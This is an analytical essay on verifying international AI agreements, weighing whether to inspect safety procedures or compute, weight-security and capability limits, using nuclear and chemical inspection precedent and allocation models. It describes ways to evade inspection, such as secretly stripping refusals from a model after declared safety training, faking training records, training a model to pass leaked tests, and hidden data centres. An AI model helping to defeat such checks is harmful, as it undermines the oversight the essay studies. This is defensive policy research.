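# Should scarce negotiating and inspection effort go to AI safety procedures or to capability limits?

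## What inspectors could check, and the argument against checking procedures

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. Arms-control treaties have relied on it since the Cold War, and since about 2023 a small research field has been working out how governments might verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers typically ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a rule about the most advanced AI systems.

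Governments have few people who can inspect an AI developer or a data centre, few negotiators who understand the subject, and limited political support for a deal. They would therefore have to choose between checking safety procedures and checking limits on what anyone may build, hold or run. Safety procedures are steps a developer agrees to carry out, such as a training method, a test before release or a report after an accident. Inspectors who spend time on procedures have less time to check limits, and the question is how much that matters.

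States want verification because it detects violations, deters states that expect detection, and gives honest states an official way to show their honesty, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). They insist on more of it when the stakes are higher. States held off from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had worked out how to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues think states may want a great deal of certainty about compliance with AI agreements, because a rival that cheated might gain so much.

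### One side proves, the other checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet had formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that has to show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. If every large AI model must go through an agreed test before release, the prover is the government whose company built the model, and it answers for that company. The verifier might be the rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, or a third body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

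In a deal between two powers, each state is both a verifier, which wants to see everything, and a prover, which wants to show as little as it can get away with. AI makes this conflict worse than usual. An inspector can inspect a missile by walking round it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Those tools would also expose the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

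The verifier also has secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons. The questions may themselves contain such knowledge, and a prover who saw them in advance could train a model to pass without making it any safer. Much of the technical work in the field therefore goes into ways of running an agreed test without showing the verifier the data or the prover the questions.

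### Is the declaration correct, and is it complete?

Inspection usually starts with a declaration, in which the prover reports what it has and what it does. The verifier then has to find out whether the declaration is true (correctness) and whether it includes everything it should (completeness). Both terms come from nuclear inspection, and the IAEA uses them in its definition of safeguards, the measures by which it checks states' reports about nuclear material. If a state reports a certain quantity of uranium at a certain plant, inspectors can go and measure it, but that measurement doesn't show whether the state has a second plant it didn't report.

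The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts how the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities in 1991 exposed the flaw in IAEA inspections, which had concentrated on the facilities that states declared. Iraq ran part of its covert programme close to the open research sites that the agency was already inspecting, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors had to look for undeclared material as well.

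Completeness is harder to check because of what Harack and colleagues describe as an asymmetry in the burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one, or that no team on its territory is doing a forbidden kind of work. Inspectors therefore look for gaps in the declarations and count some input that exists in a known and finite amount. If a state owns 100,000 AI chips and the verifier has confirmed what 95,000 of them were doing, any hidden work could have used at most the other 5,000. This is called compute accounting, where "compute" means the computation that trains and runs AI, counted in chips or in operations. The reasoning fails if the state has a secret supply of chips, though every chip factory it hides takes money and skilled people away from its open ones.

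Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's two questions and found that AI needed a finer division, so they split the checking of large-scale AI work into four subgoals. They define large-scale work as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | How a prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work matches its description | Report one training run and carry out another |
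| 1.B | Declared work has the properties that the rule requires | Report a release truthfully and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval |
| 2.A | The prover has accounted for all large-scale use of its known data centres | Train a secret model on declared chips |
| 2.B | There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Build an undeclared site |

Subgoal 1.A is what the IAEA calls correctness, and 2.A and 2.B together are what it calls completeness. Subgoal 1.B is an addition, needed because a true and complete declaration can still describe something forbidden. Of the four, only 1.B depends much on what the rule says. The others mostly require finding out which models, data and code the prover used, whatever the rule.

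A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest chance among its subgoals. If inspectors would catch nine cheats in ten on three of the subgoals and two in ten on the remaining one, the regime catches about two in ten. More inspectors anywhere but at the weak point change almost nothing. (The rule of thumb has a hole in it, as its inventors admit: a prover could commit several small violations under different subgoals, each too small to notice, that add up to a large one.)

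Engineers have begun to use this division to describe what their devices cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes equipment that records a short digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the prover can later show that its declared work would have produced exactly that traffic. The design applies to 1.A and 2.A, but not to data centres the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) instead divides the subject into the rules of an agreement, the institution that enforces them and the technical means of checking, and covers only the last. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would take up much of the negotiators' time.

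### Four things to check

The candidates for inspection are easier to compare as actual rules. The figures here are invented.

- A safety procedure: before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer runs an agreed set of tests for help with biological weapons and files the results.
- A compute cap: no training run uses more than 10^27 operations. (Another version caps the chips that a state may own.)
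- Weight security: the developer keeps the weights of its strongest models inside named data centres, on machines that meet an agreed standard against theft and unauthorised copying.
- A capability ceiling: nobody trains or runs a model that scores above 60 per cent on an agreed test of unaided hacking.

The four items above are enough to show the choice, though the list could be longer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt to AI development would also have to restrict some research, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for a limit on compute. The paper lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions.

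Not every measure other than the procedure is a capability limit. Weight security, for example, limits who holds a model, but a stolen copy can do exactly what the original can. There is still reason to want weight security, because it may help with other rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that if the weights cannot leave a data centre, a verifier who watches that data centre closely can watch every use of the model.

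A compute cap limits AI capability indirectly, by limiting one of its ingredients. Scher and Thiergart think the ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that its system is safe. But they judge the understanding of AI safety too undeveloped to discuss that properly, so they use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger. That proxy may become less reliable as algorithms improve. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of their deliberately pessimistic premises, that better algorithms could drastically raise what a given amount of compute can produce.

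Only the ceiling acts on capability itself, and it does so through a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. This makes it very similar to the procedure at the top of the list, "Test every model," which becomes a limit once some score forbids something. Two of the sample rules that Baker and colleagues give show how small the difference is. One requires developers to test their most advanced models regularly for risks to international security, and the other requires them to stop developing or widely releasing a model while it would pose unmanageable risks. If a number replaced "unmanageable," the second rule would be a ceiling. The same people may run the same test in both cases, so a comparison is flawed if it counts the burden of testing under "procedures" and the benefit of a ceiling under "limits."

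Other classifications have the same problem. Harack and colleagues sort AI rules by whether they govern how developers create models, how models behave, or how people control them. The first category includes both procedures, such as a ban on a risky training technique, and limits, such as a maximum model size.

### The argument in four premises

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists safety testing among the things a verifier might confirm, but singles out compute as one of the most promising, because chips are physical, countable, and made in very few places (TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones). An inspector who spends a week confirming that a developer ran its tests learns only that the tests took place, whereas a week spent counting chips gives an upper bound on what anybody could train on them. This comparison can make checking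 tests look like a poor use of scarce inspectors.

That step requires four premises, all of which must hold. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Scher and Thiergart make a similar case for compute thresholds, but they do not argue against inspecting procedures. If governments cannot move effort from procedures to limits, if the same effort would achieve less on limits, or if rivals would refuse limits anyway, then giving up on procedures gains little or nothing. If the premises are only partly true, the conclusion is also only partly true.

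1. Capacity is limited, and governments can move it from procedures to limits. Capacity here means two things: inspector effort, which is the working time of qualified inspectors, and diplomatic capacity, which is leaders' attention, negotiators' time, and the concessions and domestic support a government can spend on a deal. Few people would dispute that both are scarce. Whether they can move is less clear, since someone who can judge a test for biological risk may be no use at tracing the power supply of a server hall. The section on inspector effort takes this up, along with how to measure what a week of it buys.

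2. Effort spent on limits buys more assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that the danger is lower, and it takes more than a clean inspection. The rule also has to be valid, in the sense that a good part of the risk would disappear if everyone really kept it. Baker and colleagues make the point about limits in particular: a verifier could be sure that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, and it would still need a separate analysis to know whether that addressed the worry behind the rule. As a crude illustration, multiply the two. A rule that inspectors can confirm with 90 per cent confidence, and that removes a tenth of the risk, comes out at 0.09. A rule they can confirm with only 50 per cent confidence, but that removes half the risk, comes out at 0.25. Which of these looks more like a procedure and which more like a cap is a matter for evidence, and the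 sections on inspecting procedures, compute, weights and capability go through it one target at a time.

3. Work on procedures does not make limits cheaper to check. If the same equipment, access and staff serve both, a government that drops procedures saves less than it expects, and one that starts with procedures has already paid for part of its later limits. Harack thinks a single verification system could show compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements alike. That depends on which subgoals each rule needs, which is the business of the section on when checking one target makes the others cheaper.

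4. Limits could be agreed if capacity were freed. Here the obstacle might be a shortage of negotiators and inspectors, or it might be that the rivals do not want limits. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers one way to frame it, with a mathematical model of two countries that consider pausing work on the most advanced AI. In the model, cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret dash ahead costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. Cheaper monitoring helps a good deal: halving its cost carries the agreement to month 31.8, while safety research that both sides match and verify carries it to month 25.5. Freed inspectors bear on the cost side of that comparison. They do nothing for a government that sees little to gain. The section on what a weak agreement does to the chance of a strong one looks at this premise, with the US–China talks of 2026 as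 the live case.

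## Inspector effort: how scarce it is and how to measure what it buys

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical weapons sites and chemical factories, have rationed inspectors for decades. Their accounts are the closest thing to evidence for the first premise, that capacity is scarce but movable. The AI institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 also matter because they already employ some of the people an AI agreement would need.

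### What governments pay for now

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million a year, 39 per cent of the agency's operating budget. Staff had proposed a budget that would rise with inflation, but member states agreed only to keep it at its 2025 level in euros, which cut €51 million from the whole agency's plans over the two years.

An undated IAEA brochure puts the core group of inspectors at just over 275. In 2023, according to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, or about 51 days each. They spent less time than that beside nuclear material, because the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) includes travel and rest in its count of field days. Spending on verification that year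 was €161.8 million from the regular budget and €28.4 million from extra contributions, or roughly €13,600 per field day. An extra field day would cost much less, since the same money also pays for headquarters analysts and equipment.

The IAEA's safeguards workload has grown in recent years, with more agreements, nuclear material and sites to cover, and the agency says its funding has not kept up. Even a closed plant stays under safeguards until inspectors confirm that it has been decommissioned. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It could conclude that all nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them.

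The chemical inspectorate is much smaller. In November 2025 its member states approved a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The decision allows 210 inspections of the chemical industry in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India's delegation complained in a statement to the same meeting, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), that 241 a year had been normal before the COVID-19 pandemic. Thirty-two states were behind with their contributions.

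Syria shows how long a large new job can take an inspectorate of that size. After the Assad government fell, the OPCW (2026) learned that over 100 locations may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme, and inspectors have to visit and assess each one. Between March 2025 and April 2026 they visited 20, several of them more than once. At that pace, the rest would take more than four years.

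The bodies that might supply AI inspectors are younger, and the firmest figures for them date from 2023 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with far less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the makers of general-purpose models, would employ more than 140 people, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators.

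On these figures, Britain alone spends more than twice as much on its AI institute as the whole world spends on the OPCW's verification work, so money is not the obvious bottleneck. The British and American institutes test models mostly by agreement with the companies, and none of the three has the right to enter a data centre in a rival country or staff trained to search one.

Some of this scarcity is a choice. The governments that held the IAEA's budget flat could have paid for more inspectors, and a government that badly wanted compute inspected could hire people for it without taking anyone off work on safety procedures. But hiring qualified people takes time, even when there is money for it. The IAEA lists the availability of skilled workers, and the loss of knowledge when experienced staff leave, among the main challenges of its verification programme. The number of people who can do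 the work is close to fixed over a year or two but can change substantially over ten years.

### How the inspectorates choose where to go

Within a fixed budget, the IAEA has moved away from visiting every similar facility equally often. Its staff now write a plan for each state, called a "state-level approach," based on "acquisition path analysis." They list the ways that state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and set inspection targets for the steps along each path. By the end of 2023 the agency had such plans for 135 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded nuclear material in all states with those agreements.

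The plans let the agency shift effort. Once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, it can inspect the declared sites less often and less intensively. It did so in 70 states in 2023.

Many governments feared that state-by-state planning would let the agency pick on countries it disliked. In its account of the method, the IAEA (2014) promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and said that checking nuclear accounts in the field would stay at the core of the system. These promises mean inspectors can't simply leave a well-behaved country and spend the year in a suspicious one.

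They also rarely visit the countries that an AI agreement would have to start with. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and only at facilities that the agency picks from lists the states provide. In 2023 the agency applied safeguards at ten facilities across all five countries.

The OPCW has less freedom because its treaty fixes much of the allocation. For the two lowest-risk groups of chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspectorate to choose sites partly at random. It also limits each country to three inspections a year plus five per cent of its declared plants, with a ceiling of 20. A country with 100 such plants can receive eight inspections, and a country with 1,000 can receive 20. These rules, written in the early 1990s, still govern where inspectors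 go. If an AI treaty contained a quota of safety audits, a later director who wanted to move auditors' time to counting chips would have to reopen the treaty.

### Can an evaluator count chips?

A quota isn't the only thing that ties people to a task. The four targets call for different skills.

| Target | Typical work | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety procedures | Read training and test records, interview staff, repeat some of the tests | Auditors, interviewers, machine-learning engineers |
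| Compute | Trace chips and power supplies, examine meters and seals, compare logs with declared work | Hardware and electrical engineers, satellite-image analysts, machine-learning engineers |
| Weight security | Attack the systems that hold the weights, examine locks, access rights and staff vetting | Security engineers, professional hackers |
| Measured capability | Build tests, run them, look for models that hide what they can do | Machine-learning researchers, biologists, specialists in hacking |

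Research on AI verification is similarly divided. Baker and colleagues sort the open problems into hardware, computer science and organisation, and progress on a tamper-proof server case does little to help detect faked training data.

Inspectors aren't interchangeable, even within one speciality. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency had others, yet it reported that the decision "directly and seriously affected" its work in Iran, especially at the enrichment plants. A state that can veto individual inspectors can reduce an inspectorate's most useful capacity without changing its headcount.

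Machine-learning engineers who have run large training jobs are the main exception, since three of the four rows need them. An engineer who can tell whether a training log is genuine can audit a procedure or check that declared chips did their declared work. Time these engineers spend on procedures is therefore unavailable for limits, and both sides would probably run out of them first. Lawyers, interpreters and the officials who negotiate access can also work on any target.

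The further ahead a government plans, the more freely it can move the others. The OPCW authorises its posts two years at a time, so a decision now can change who it employs in 2028, but it can't turn a biologist on staff into an electrical engineer by next month. Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for budgets and recruitment, and poorly for current staff.

### What a week of inspection is worth

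To compare targets, an inspectorate needs to know what extra effort adds to safety. Three numbers matter, and the added assurance is their product:

**added assurance = v × Δd × r**

Here v is the rule's validity, expressed as a share of the risk. Δd is how much the extra effort raises the chance of detecting a violation in time, and r is the chance that other states respond to a detection in a way that stops the violation or removes the gain from it. Dividing the result by the inspector-weeks spent gives assurance per inspector-week.

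Suppose a rule would remove 40 per cent of the risk, ten more weeks would raise the chance of timely detection from 30 to 40 per cent, and states would respond effectively half the time. The ten weeks would add 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the expected reduction in risk, or 0.002 a week. If any of the three numbers is zero, the extra weeks add nothing.

Detecting violations in time requires a deadline. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and it aims to detect the diversion of that much highly enriched uranium within a month. An AI agreement would need its own deadline. If a secret training run takes three months, discovering it in the second month is much more useful than discovering it in the fifth, when the model already exists and its owners may have copied it.

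The chance of detection also depends on access, which inspectors can't supply by working harder. In North Korea and Iran, another hundred inspectors would have made almost no difference to Δd, because the IAEA had little or no access. The agency has carried out no verification on the ground in North Korea since April 2009. In 2023 its staff kept buying satellite images of the Yongbyon nuclear site and training for a possible return, but without entry they could not confirm whether the facilities there were operating. In Iran, the IAEA (2025) reported to its board that inspection stopped when Israel's attacks began in June 2025. It stopped altogether again in February 2026. The head of the IAEA (2026) told the board that by June the agency had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station.

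The third term, r, is an old concern in arms control. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would make a violator stop once inspectors had caught it. Iran is again an example, this time of good detection with a low r. The IAEA reported throughout 2023 that Iran was accumulating enriched uranium well beyond the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but the accumulation continued.

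The value of r may differ between procedures and limits. Two governments can both check a shortfall of 5,000 chips, but a complaint that a developer ran its biological tests carelessly invites a long argument, which gives a reluctant government an excuse not to act. This favours limits. On the other hand, a careless test can easily be rerun, while an illegal training run may require sanctions or worse, which governments might be reluctant to impose. Nobody has data on either effect for AI.

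### A hundred inspector-weeks

The formula uses added assurance, which is easily confused with average assurance per week. The first weeks of inspection usually catch the easy cases, and later weeks yield less. An inspectorate whose work on compute has produced a great deal per week so far may therefore be wrong to conclude that the next week should go there too.

An invented example shows how much this matters. An inspectorate has 100 inspector-weeks to divide between procedures and compute. If it spends x weeks on a target, the assurance it obtains is

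**v(1 − e^(−x/k))**

where v is the validity of the rule and k measures how slowly the target yields to inspection. After k weeks inspectors have obtained about 63 per cent of what the target has to offer, and after 3k weeks about 95 per cent. For simplicity, other states always respond effectively (r = 1). Procedures get v = 0.10 and k = 10, because the rule removes only a tenth of the risk but records are quick to inspect. Compute gets v = 0.40 and k = 50, so the rule removes four times as much risk and takes five times as long to check.

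| Weeks on procedures | Weeks on compute | Value from procedures | Value from compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.063 | 0.334 | 0.397 |
| 18.5 | 81.5 | 0.084 | 0.322 | 0.406 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.095 | 0.301 | 0.396 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.099 | 0.253 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

The best plan gives procedures 18.5 weeks, and even an equal split does slightly better than putting all the effort into compute. If the inspectorate had to choose one target, it should choose compute, which gives 0.35 against 0.10 for procedures, an average return of 0.0035 a week against 0.001.

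The reason is the marginal return, the gain from one more week, which equals (v/k)e^(−x/k). The first week on procedures adds about 0.010. The hundredth week on compute adds about 0.0011, so moving that week to procedures multiplies its value by nine. Moving more weeks keeps paying until the two marginal returns are equal:

**0.010 e^(−x/10) = 0.008 e^(−(100−x)/50)**

This gives x ≈ 18.5, where one more week on either target adds about 0.0016. But spending anywhere from 10 to 30 weeks on procedures comes within 0.01 of the best total.

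If v were only 0.01 for procedures, meaning that perfect compliance would remove one per cent of the risk, the first week spent on them would add 0.001. That is less than the hundredth week on compute adds, so all 100 weeks should go to compute. This holds for any v below about 0.011. With v at 0.10, all the weeks should go to compute only if procedures are so slow to inspect that k exceeds about 92. So anyone who wants to give procedures no inspectors has to show that procedures remove almost no risk or are very laborious to check, and showing that compute caps are better isn't enough. The next section covers the evidence on how much risk procedures remove.

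The example is also too favourable to compute because its curve starts rising in the first week, as though inspectors could begin immediately. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious work on equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round chip-based and device-based checks until research advances, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with much less preparation.

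Suppose, then, that the first 40 weeks spent on compute only build and install equipment and detect nothing. With 100 weeks the inspectorate should still pay that price and keep about 12 weeks for procedures, for a total of 0.32. With fewer than about 53 weeks it should forget compute and spend everything on procedures. Here scarcity supports procedures, the opposite of what the argument against them assumes. (Procedures have set-up costs too, since somebody must first agree on what a proper test is. If those costs were as large, the reversal would disappear.)

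The best allocation also depends on inspectors' skills. Suppose 40 of the 100 weeks belong to evaluators and 60 to hardware engineers, with each group working on its own target, for a total of 0.378. If evaluators were as effective as engineers on compute, moving 20 of their weeks there would raise the total to 0.406. If they were only a fifth as effective, the move would lower it slightly, to 0.375.

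### Cheaters take the least-watched route

Adding up the value of two targets assumes that the dangers are separate and that nobody reacts to the inspectors' plans. This suits accidents and negligence, since a company that forgets to run a test isn't responding to the inspection schedule.

A state that has decided to cheat studies the inspection schedule, which is why Baker and colleagues rate a regime by its weakest check. Suppose a state can evade a compute cap by doing a forbidden training run either on declared chips or at a hidden site. Suppose also that x weeks of inspection would catch the run with probability 1 − e^(−x/k), where k is 20 for declared chips and 80 for hidden sites, which are four times as slow to search. These numbers are also invented. If the inspectorate divided 100 weeks equally, it would catch 92 per cent of forbidden runs on declared chips and 46 per cent at hidden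 sites. The state would choose the hidden site, so the regime's real detection rate would be 46 per cent, and a fifty-first week on declared chips would not raise it. Moving 30 weeks from declared chips to hidden sites would bring both rates to 63 per cent, a gain of 17 points for the regime as a whole.

IAEA planners do something similar when they set targets along each acquisition path. A visit may keep a path closed even when inspectors find nothing and nobody expected them to.

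The same reasoning applies to the choice between procedures and compute, using the figures in the table. A government that wants to build a dangerous model could declare it and falsify its tests, or train an undeclared model above the cap. The harm it can expect to get away with on each route is the value of the rule times the chance of escaping the inspectors, v·e^(−x/k), and it picks the route where this is larger.

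The plan that was best when the values were added together spends 18.5 weeks on procedures. Under that plan, the cheat can expect 0.016 from falsified tests and 0.078 from the secret run, so it trains in secret. If inspectors spend every week on compute, the secret run is worth only 0.054, but falsifying tests is worth the full 0.10 because nobody checks them. The best plan against such an opponent spends roughly 5 weeks on procedures and 95 on compute, which makes both routes worth about 0.06.

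A deliberate cheat therefore reduces the share for procedures from 18.5 weeks to 5. The share stays above zero because, if inspectors never read test records, every developer would know that forging them was safe. With v = 0.01 for procedures, the share does fall to zero, as before, because nobody would bother with a route that leads to so little.

The choice between the two calculations depends on where the danger comes from. If the main worry is that competent, honest developers in both countries will miss something, the values add and procedures deserve a substantial minority of the effort. If the main worry is that a rival government will run a secret programme, most of the inspection weeks should go to the hidden route. Negotiating governments tend to worry about the second danger, but that doesn't make the first one smaller.

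### How much checking deters

A state doesn't need to be certain of being caught before it gives up cheating. It only needs to expect a loss. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty worked out this kind of problem for nuclear safeguards, and their *Compliance Quantified* (1996) treats inspection as a game between an inspector and an inspected party with opposed interests. In its simplest form, a state that cheats and escapes gains g, a state that cheats and gets caught loses c, and a state that complies gets zero. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average only when

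**(1 − p)g − pc > 0**

so the inspector deters the state once p reaches g/(g + c). Below that level a rational state still cheats, though inspectors may catch it. Above it, more inspections deter nobody further.

In this illustration, the penalty is 3 for both targets. Skipping a test saves a developer some time and embarrassment, so the gain is set at 1. A secret training run might win a lasting lead, so the gain is set at 9. Inspectors then need a detection rate of 25 per cent for procedures and 75 per cent for compute. On the curves in the 100-week example, those rates take about 3 weeks and 69 weeks, leaving 28.

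Raising the penalty for the secret run from 3 to 9 would cut the required rate to 50 per cent and the weeks on compute from 69 to 35. Diplomats who obtain a credible threat of sanctions can therefore save as much inspection time as a recruitment drive would add. Cutting the penalty to 1 would raise the required rate to 90 per cent, which takes 115 weeks, more than the inspectorate has, so it couldn't deter the secret run at all. Weeks spent on compute would still give it some chance of catching one, but deterring skipped tests would take only about 7 weeks even at that lower penalty, and may be a more reliable use of its time.

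Game theory also suggests that inspectors should announce how likely they are to inspect. Suppose inspections are costly and the inspector decides each year whether to carry one out. If the state always complies, the inspector is tempted not to inspect, and if the inspector never inspects, the state is tempted to cheat. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably and some cheating occurs. The inspector does better by publicly committing in advance to a probability of inspection high enough that cheating is not worthwhile, because the state then complies. The OPCW's partly random choice of plants works this way, since factories know the odds of inspection but not the date. For AI, an inspectorate could announce that it will sample a given share of chips or test records each quarter, as long as its funders cannot quietly cut that share later.

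The weakness of this analysis is that it depends on estimates of g and c, and no one knows how much a state would gain from a secret lead in AI. If leaders believe that the gain is enormous, the required detection rate approaches 100 per cent. At a gain 99 times the penalty, the required rate is 99 per cent, which would take about 230 weeks on the compute curve. Sensible people with different estimates of g would reach opposite conclusions about whether inspecting compute is feasible with the available effort.

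The physicist Allan Krass examined the same difficulty for nuclear arms in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He surveyed the satellites, radars and seismic stations of the time, but treated the question in his title as political as well as technical. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, had already given a practical answer in 1979. Arguing for an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, he said verification was adequate if the United States could identify any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond.

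That standard allows small violations to go undetected, which frees inspectors for other work, but it requires agreement on how large a violation must be to matter. For nuclear inspectors, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI has no equivalent, whether in chips, operations or test scores. Without one, two governments could agree on the whole calculation above and still disagree about whether 69 weeks on compute was the right amount.

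## Inspecting safety procedures: what it takes and what a clean result shows

The arithmetic in the last section depended on how much risk a safety procedure removes when developers follow it, and how many weeks inspectors need to find out whether they did. Nobody has measured either number, but following an inspector through a single rule gives a rough idea of both. Suppose two governments agree that every frontier model, meaning one close to the most capable in existence, must get agreed safety training and pass agreed tests before release. Safety training comes after a model's main training and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions. A company declares that it has complied, and an inspector arrives to check.

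### Four steps through one rule

The inspector begins with records, such as training logs, test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. How long the work takes depends on how sure she needs to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks to a few months. They mostly question the model from outside, as a customer would, though they can also read its written-out reasoning and switch its safety filters on and off. At the next level, which takes months, auditors get partial access to the system's internals, read unredacted safety cases and interview staff in several departments.

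Five auditors spending eight weeks on one company would use 40 inspector-weeks, and that would still be a fairly light audit by this standard. A treaty would cover several companies, so the ten weeks allowed for procedures in the earlier example look optimistic.

Inspection also has drawbacks for the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which considers having outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules, lists several, including leaks of sensitive information, expense and damage to reputation. Companies could reduce all of these by copying how other industries work with their auditors, but that is harder when the auditor works for a rival government.

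Records are good evidence of carelessness. An inspector can spot a missing approval, or a test dated after the release, in an afternoon. Records are much weaker evidence of honesty, because the developer wrote them. An inspector who has run large training jobs may notice that a log looks too tidy, but a state that wants to deceive her can employ engineers who are just as good.

The inspector then interviews the staff to compare the records with what people remember. Few people can do this well, because the interviewer has to know enough machine learning to notice when an answer makes no sense, and keep to a narrow list of agreed topics so that nobody gives away trade secrets. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews are, since that depends on how well the people involved can lie. Interviews work best against large conspiracies, which are hard to keep quiet. A secret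 training run on thousands of chips needs a lot of people, but removing the safety training from a finished model may need only a handful. So interviews are probably better at detecting violations of a compute cap than of a safety-training rule.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding is uncomfortable for a company that publicly worries about the speed of AI, which suggests that METR had real access. But Anthropic chose to be inspected, and a company with something to hide wouldn't have invited METR.

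For the third step, the inspector re-runs part of the training. She needs the model's weights at several stages, the training data, the code, and a computer that both sides trust. She picks segments of the declared safety training at random, repeats them, and checks that she gets roughly the same result. If the developer faked a share f of the segments and she re-runs n of them, she finds at least one fake with probability

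**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 5 per cent of the segments are faked, an inspector who re-runs 60 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If only 0.5 per cent are faked, her chance falls to 26 per cent, and she would need to re-run about 600 segments to get back to 95. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a fake, which is optimistic. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to report results it never computed that still pass a re-run, unless inspectors add further tests.

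A developer could cheat more easily by doing all the agreed safety training, declaring every step truthfully, and then removing the refusals with a little undeclared training. Every declared segment would reproduce perfectly, so f would be zero and no number of re-runs would reveal the extra training. Removing refusals takes very little computation compared with building the model, whereas Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They note that inspectors might be able to confirm a rule for 90 per cent of a model's training data but not for all of it.

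In the last step, the inspector checks whether the developer released the model it tested, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one of the weights on the servers that answer customers. The fingerprints will differ if the developer changed the model after the tests, and the tests themselves may detect an earlier change. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the released model inside a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a confidential test of this general kind with Anthropic, but today's chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state.

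The fingerprint check makes the third step, re-running the safety training, look less necessary. If inspectors know that the tested model and the released model are identical, and the tests are good, it hardly matters how the developer trained it. Re-running the training is only worthwhile where the tests might miss something it was supposed to fix. That is a real possibility, but an inspectorate short of engineers should probably check fingerprints first.

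| Step | Skill | Access | What the inspector still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records | Auditors, a machine-learning engineer | Logs, test results, release decisions | Whether the developer wrote them honestly |
| Interview staff | Interviewers who know machine learning, interpreters | Employees who can speak without fear of punishment | Whether a small group is lying |
| Re-run some of the training | Machine-learning engineers | Weights, data, code, a computer both sides trust | Whether the developer did more training that it didn't declare |
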